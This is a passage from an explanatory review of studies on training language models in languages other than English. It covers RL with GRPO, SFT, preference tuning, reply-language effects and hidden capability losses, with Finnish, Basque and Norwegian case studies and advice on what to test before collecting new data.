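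Machine translation was good enough to produce these gains. However, the commands in the API task kept their English names, and a program marked the answers to both tasks, so a model could do well on either without writing a good sentence in Bengali.

### Reinforcement learning in 11 languages

In *GRPO Beyond English*, Dobler, Scozzafava and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test with GRPO, which makes a model's more successful rollouts more likely. They used nine models with 1 billion to 8 billion parameters, including both base models and finished assistants. They trained each model separately in each of 11 languages, and once more in all 11 together. Each run had 500 steps, with 64 prompts per step and eight rollouts per prompt, or 256,000 rollouts per run.

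The training tasks were 62 kinds of puzzle that a program can generate and check, such as mazes, equations and small sudokus. The program made a kind of puzzle harder once a model succeeded in more than 70% of its recent attempts. A model that was weak in Swahili could therefore practise on easier puzzles in Swahili than in English, and didn't have to learn from problems it never solved.

The table shows average gains over the starting models, in percentage points, on new puzzles of the kinds used in training.

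| Tested language | Trained in that language | Trained in the best other language | Trained in English |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 25.6 | 24.6 (Spanish) | 21.8 |
| German | 26.4 | 24.7 (Spanish) | 22.9 |
| Bengali | 30.7 | 25.6 (Telugu) | 22.7 |
| Telugu | 31.2 | 23.1 (Bengali) | 18.9 |
| Swahili | 32.2 | 20.5 (Telugu) | 17.3 |

Training in Spanish improved performance in French by only 1.0 point less than training in French did. For Swahili, training in any other language gave a gain more than 11 points smaller than training in Swahili, and English gave little more than half the gain. English was not the best substitute for any of these languages. The best substitute for Swahili was Telugu, an unrelated language, so developers can't rely on language families to choose a substitute.

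The advantage of training in the tested language nearly disappeared on 30 other kinds of puzzle that the models had not practised. On these, training in Swahili raised the Swahili score by 7.4 points and training in English raised it by 5.9. The French score rose by 8.8 points with English training and 8.7 with French training. A likely reason is that the puzzles came from templates, so a model trained in Swahili learned the Swahili wording of particular puzzles as well as how to solve them. Learning that wording is useful to a company with one fixed task, but it matters less for a general assistant.

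Training in all 11 languages worked well for the three base models. On the puzzles they had practised, it scored, on average, within 0.3 points of training in the best single substitute for each tested language, and a developer could identify that substitute only by trying them all. It did worse than training in the tested language alone, but each language supplied only about an eleventh of the prompts.

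### SFT and RL across languages

In *Beyond English-Centric Training*, Huang, Ding and colleagues (2025) compared SFT with reinforcement learning, which neither previous study had done. They trained copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Base on mathematical problems in one language, using either SFT on worked solutions or GRPO, then tested them in ten languages. This comes close to the fair test that earlier transfer studies lacked, although the reward came from checked answers rather than human preferences. The scores below are percentages of correct answers on MGSM.

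| Training | English | German | Swahili | Average of ten languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.4 | 33.5 | 7.3 | 31.8 |
| SFT in English | 64.7 | 50.7 | 6.9 | 45.2 |
| RL in English | 85.8 | 70.8 | 9.5 | 62.7 |
| SFT in German | 63.9 | 57.5 | 8.4 | 46.3 |
| RL in German | 91.0 | 80.5 | 15.9 | 71.5 |

RL was far ahead of SFT on average, and it was also ahead with a second base model, SmolLM3-3B. But the two methods learned from different solutions. When Huang and colleagues used SFT on correct solutions from the model already trained with RL in German, SFT's average rose from 46.3 to 66.8, so most of RL's advantage came from the solutions it had found.

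The other results are less one-sided. On a harder mathematics test, SFT in English beat RL in English on German questions, 56.0 to 50.9, although RL had the higher average. On a science test with four options per question, RL scored 26% to 27% and SFT 10% to 18%. Guessing would score about 25%, so RL's lead is little evidence of better scientific reasoning. The SFT models probably scored below chance because they often failed to give an answer the marking program could read.

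RL in any language also did little for Swahili. The base model solved only 7.3% of the Swahili problems, and even after the best training in the table it solved fewer than 16%. Its Swahili was probably too weak for it to interpret many of the questions, and training on mathematics could not fix that.

### Reasoning in English

RL in German beat RL in English, which is the most surprising result. Huang and colleagues suggest that German grammar may encourage strategies that carry over between languages. Their figures for reply language suggest a simpler explanation, that the model trained in German may have done better because it reasoned mostly in English. On the harder mathematics test, the model trained in English answered 96% of German questions in German, while the one trained in German answered none consistently in German. In the example they print, it reasons in English with a few German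 nouns.

On that test's English questions the two models were level, with 62.7% for English training and 62.8% for German. German training therefore hadn't made the model better at mathematics there. It had made the model stop working in German, in which it was weaker. (On MGSM, German training did improve the English score as well, so this may not be the whole explanation.)

The German-trained model still never replied in German when instructed to use the language of the question. Adding a reward for doing so made it reply in German 99.9% of the time, but reduced its average accuracy across six languages from 61.4% to 52.0%. Someone choosing by accuracy alone would therefore pick the version that answers German speakers in English.

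Dobler and colleagues found that reasoning in the language of the prompt lowered scores much less. They gave models a bonus on correct answers for reasoning either in English or in the language of the prompt. In languages used for training, average scores were 1.3 to 4.1 points higher with the English bonus, depending on the model. The difference was larger in Bengali, Telugu and Swahili than in French or German, and for one small model it exceeded 10 points in some languages. Dobler and colleagues point out that the earlier experiment covered fewer models and combined its reward with prompts that forced the language.

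The bonus for reasoning in the prompt's language works only if the model already does this occasionally, because GRPO can't reinforce what never occurs. Dobler and colleagues used it only where at least 2.5% of the model's initial reasoning was in the prompt's language. If users don't need to read the reasoning, a developer can avoid most of this problem by letting the model reason in English and checking only that the final reply is in the user's language.

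### Severe losses that an average can hide

Reinforcement learning usually preserves existing abilities better than SFT, but some of these runs seriously damaged them. The table shows how the scores of Qwen3-4B, a finished assistant, changed on two groups of mathematics tests. The changes are in percentage points, averaged over all the tested languages.

| Training language | Easier mathematics | Hard mathematics |
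|---|---|---|
| English | +0.5 | −4.2 |
| Chinese | +0.1 | −17.8 |
| German | +1.1 | −22.6 |
| Swahili | +1.5 | −25.5 |
| Russian | +0.8 | −27.9 |
| All 11 languages | +0.7 | −22.4 |

Training this model in German slightly improved its results on the easier problems, but its scores on hard problems fell by 23.8 points in German and 35.4 in English. Testing only the easier problems would have missed this loss. Including some English prompts did not reliably prevent it, since training in all 11 languages was almost as harmful.

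Some losses appeared only in particular languages. Training Qwen3-4B in Swahili lowered its score on puzzles about English words by 19.2 points when the instructions were in English, but raised it by 6.6 points when they were in Swahili. Testing the model only in Swahili would not have revealed this loss either.

The base models did not collapse in this way. Qwen3-4B-Base gained about 14 points on hard mathematics from the same kind of training, probably because it had no earlier post-training to lose. Dobler and colleagues did not use a KL penalty, although one might have limited the damage, and they ran each combination once, with the same settings for all. More careful tuning might avoid some of these losses, but a team adding a language to a finished assistant should retest everything the assistant could already do.

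### Finnish: a few hundred examples to change the reply language

In *Got Compute, but No Data*, Zosa, Komulainen and Pyysalo (2025) distinguished following an instruction from replying in the right language. Their base model, Poro 34B, had already been pretrained on 129 billion tokens of Finnish. They tuned it on 4,692 English conversations and different shares of the same conversations, which Poro had translated into Finnish. They then tested it on precise Finnish instructions, such as a request to include a certain word.

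| Finnish examples added | Finnish instructions followed | Replies in Finnish |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.4% | 47.5% |
| About 400 | 32.7% | 90.0% |
| About 4,400 | 34.5% | 95.7% |

Training on four hundred examples almost doubled the share of replies in Finnish but hardly changed how well the model followed instructions. That ability had already largely carried over from English. The test gives credit for including the required word even if the rest of the reply is in English, so its score alone would not have shown the main problem, which was that the model often didn't reply in Finnish.

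The team next tried preference training with DPO, starting from the model tuned on all the data in both languages. English preference pairs raised the Finnish score from 34.5% to 36.7%, machine-translated Finnish pairs raised it to 36.0%, and both together raised it to 37.8%. None of the three options increased the share of replies in Finnish. These differences are small for a test with 510 prompts, so there is little reason to translate preference data if English data is available. The experiment can't show what preferences from Finnish speakers would add, and nobody rated the fluency of the replies.

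Getting a model to use a language is much easier than getting it to use the language well. In *XL-Instruct*, Iyer, Rei and colleagues (2025) gave models English requests that asked for a reply in another language, and had GPT-4o compare the replies with those of GPT-4o Mini. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct won 40% of comparisons in Portuguese but 8% in Maltese. Fine-tuning on 8,000 synthetic examples raised one model's average win rate over eight languages from 7.4% to 21.5%, still far from parity with GPT-4o Mini.

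### Basque: plain text before instructions

Finnish had a base model proficient in the language. Basque is harder because the web contains roughly a thousand times less Basque text than English. *Instructing Large Language Models for Low-Resource Languages* (Sainz, Perez and colleagues, 2025) compared 18 ways of producing a Basque assistant from 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 models.

They started with the base model, a version of it with further pretraining in Basque, or Meta's instruction-tuned model. They then trained it on any combination of plain Basque text (about 3.5 billion tokens), English instructions and Basque translations of those instructions. The instruction-tuned Llama itself generated the instructions and responses, so any improvement could not have come from a stronger model.

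To judge the results, the team invited Basque speakers to put their own questions to pairs of models. In two weeks, 1,680 people made 12,890 comparisons, rating the content and the language of the answers separately. The table shows the resulting ratings (higher is better) and average accuracy on Basque benchmarks and on a set of questions about Basque culture. "Adapted" models are the instruction-tuned Llama trained further on plain Basque text together with instructions in the language shown.

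| Model | Benchmarks | Basque culture | Content rating | Language rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, instruction-tuned | 50.8 | 45.0 | 766 | 783 |
| Adapted 8B, English instructions | 62.3 | 65.2 | 1,031 | 1,036 |
| Adapted 8B, Basque instructions | 61.5 | 66.1 | 1,045 | 1,034 |
| Llama 70B, instruction-tuned | 68.1 | 53.5 | not rated | not rated |
| Adapted 70B, English instructions | 77.5 | 77.7 | 1,127 | 1,083 |
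| GPT-4o | 81.5 | 74.8 | 1,183 | 1,093 |

Plain Basque text made by far the biggest difference. Once a model had trained on it, English instructions worked about as well as Basque ones. Using both was most reliable across starting points, but the gain over English instructions alone was small. Basque speakers rated the language of the adapted 70-billion-parameter model about as highly as GPT-4o's, although the model had trained on no Basque instructions.

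Training the instruction-tuned model on plain text alone made it a worse assistant, and adding instructions in English or Basque raised its rating by nearly 100 points. Starting from the instruction-tuned model was consistently better than starting from the base model and teaching it Basque and instruction following together. So the ability to follow instructions, learned mostly in English, remained useful once the model knew more Basque. This is strong evidence that a language can need more training without needing its own instruction data.

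Knowledge of Basque culture depended more on training with Basque text than on model size. The adapted 8-billion-parameter models answered about 65% of the questions on Basque culture correctly, while the unadapted 70-billion-parameter model answered 53.5% correctly. The larger model did better on a matching set of questions about the rest of the world. The test doesn't measure whether a reply has the right tone for a Basque reader, which is also part of cultural fit.

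Some of Llama's safety training also carried over. Given unsafe requests in Basque, the adapted 8-billion-parameter model with English instructions complied 24% of the time, compared with 44% for one that started from the base model. The original Llama complied only 8% of the time, but partly because it misunderstood the requests. All the rates are multiples of 4%, which suggests the test used only about 25 requests.

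Adapting the models to Basque made them worse in English and Spanish. Among the versions that started from the instruction-tuned model, the one trained on plain Basque text and English instructions lost the least in those two languages and gained the most in Basque. Most Basque speakers also use Spanish, so a team would need to decide whether one assistant should handle both.

### Norwegian: keeping the language natural

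Training on translated responses can teach a model to write like a translator. To avoid this, *Fluent Alignment with Disfluent Judges* never showed its Norwegian model a translated response. The model started as NorMistral 11B, which had extensive further pretraining in Norwegian. It was then trained for one pass over LIMA's 1,000 English examples, followed by reinforcement learning on Norwegian prompts.

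At each step, the model wrote eight responses to each of 128 machine-translated prompts. Mistral Nemo, a multilingual language model that writes rather poor Norwegian, judged the responses with the help of a good English answer, and the algorithm reinforced the better ones. The reward therefore came from AI feedback, not human preferences, and the judge did not score fluency.

The comparison model started from the same Norwegian base model but was trained with SFT on machine-translated responses. Five native speakers compared the two models with each other and with Mistral Nemo. The table shows how often they judged the model on the left more fluent, with ties counted as half a win.

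| Comparison | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning against translated SFT | 67.5% |
| Reinforcement learning against Mistral Nemo | 91.8% |
| Translated SFT against Mistral Nemo | 87.5% |

The model trained with reinforcement learning wrote the most natural Norwegian, but a third of its comparisons with the model trained by SFT on translated data were ties. Both models beat Mistral Nemo by a much larger margin than the one between them. Their main shared advantage was pretraining in Norwegian, which probably mattered more for fluency than the choice between SFT and reinforcement learning.

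The model could become more fluent than its judge because it learned only from its own responses, which were already fluent. The judge had to understand Norwegian well enough to recognise a helpful answer, but it didn't have to write one. The team repeated the training with eight different judges and measured fluency with an automatic scorer that agreed with clear human preferences 85.5% of the time. The judges scored between 39 and 84 for fluency, while all the trained models scored between 92 and 94.

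Even a small amount of translated text reduced the model's fluency. Its final score was 91.0 when the 1,000 LIMA examples used in the short SFT stage were translated into Norwegian, compared with 94.2 when they were left in English. English SFT initially made the model answer some Norwegian prompts in English, but reinforcement learning corrected this within about 50 steps.

These results show that a team without responses by native speakers can use reinforcement learning to avoid copying a translator's mistakes. The study had no native-speaker responses to train on, so it couldn't test whether reinforcement learning produces better Norwegian than SFT on such responses. The method still needs prompts in the language and a base model that writes the language well.

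Translated text may cause a similar problem in pretraining. *MultiSynt/MT* (2026) reports that small models pretrained on translated text scored higher on standard benchmarks than models pretrained on native text. Human judges, however, found the native-text models more fluent in Swedish, Finnish, Dutch, Danish and Spanish, with Norwegian Bokmål the exception. The pattern is tentative because some languages had as few as 20 judgements, but it is another reason not to use benchmark scores to measure fluency.

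### What to test before paying for new data

No study has tried a complete sequence of remedies on one language, but the evidence suggests a sensible order. A team working on Norwegian, for example, should first test the best model available to it on a few hundred requests written by native speakers, then compare the answers with those it gives to English translations of the same requests. If the model fails in both languages, it probably lacks the skill for the task, and Norwegian data is unlikely to be the best remedy. If it fails only in Norwegian, native speakers can record whether the problem is the facts, the language of the reply, the quality of the writing or the fit with local customs.

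This first test may be enough. GPT-4o's Basque was already as good as that of the best specialised model, and newer models may do better. If the only fault is that the model replies in English, a clear instruction to use Norwegian is worth trying first. This takes almost no effort, though it had no effect on the German-trained model in Huang and colleagues' experiments.

If the model writes the language badly or doesn't know basic local facts, the next step is continued pretraining on plain text, because a few hundred example responses can't fix either problem. The Basque results support starting from an instruction-tuned model and mixing English instructions into the text so that the model keeps behaving as an assistant. A team whose model already writes well can skip this stage, which needs far more text and computation than a small round of SFT. After any such training, the team should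 repeat its tests, including hard problems, in English and every other language it serves.

If the model now writes the language well but still replies in the wrong language or misses instructions, a small multilingual mixture is worth trying. In Finnish, about 400 examples fixed most of the wrong-language replies. For a language such as Swahili, which gained much less from training in other languages, the mixture should include examples of the actual task in Swahili. The team could train a second copy with the same number of extra English examples to test whether the language of the new data matters. It should have native speakers write the responses if possible, or use reinforcement learning on the model's own responses if it can find a judge that understands the language.

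Preferences from native speakers are the most expensive remedy and have the least evidence behind them. The Finnish preference data was machine-translated, and Sainz and colleagues collected thousands of Basque preferences but had not yet trained a model on them. Native speakers' preferences are most likely to help with faults that only native speakers notice, such as a reply that is correct but too formal. A team can cheaply test whether it needs them by collecting a few hundred comparisons and checking how often an existing judge or reward model agrees with them. In the Norwegian study, individual speakers agreed with the majority on 83% of the pairs where they had a preference. If the existing judge agrees with the team's comparisons about as often, buying thousands more is unlikely to improve the judge much.
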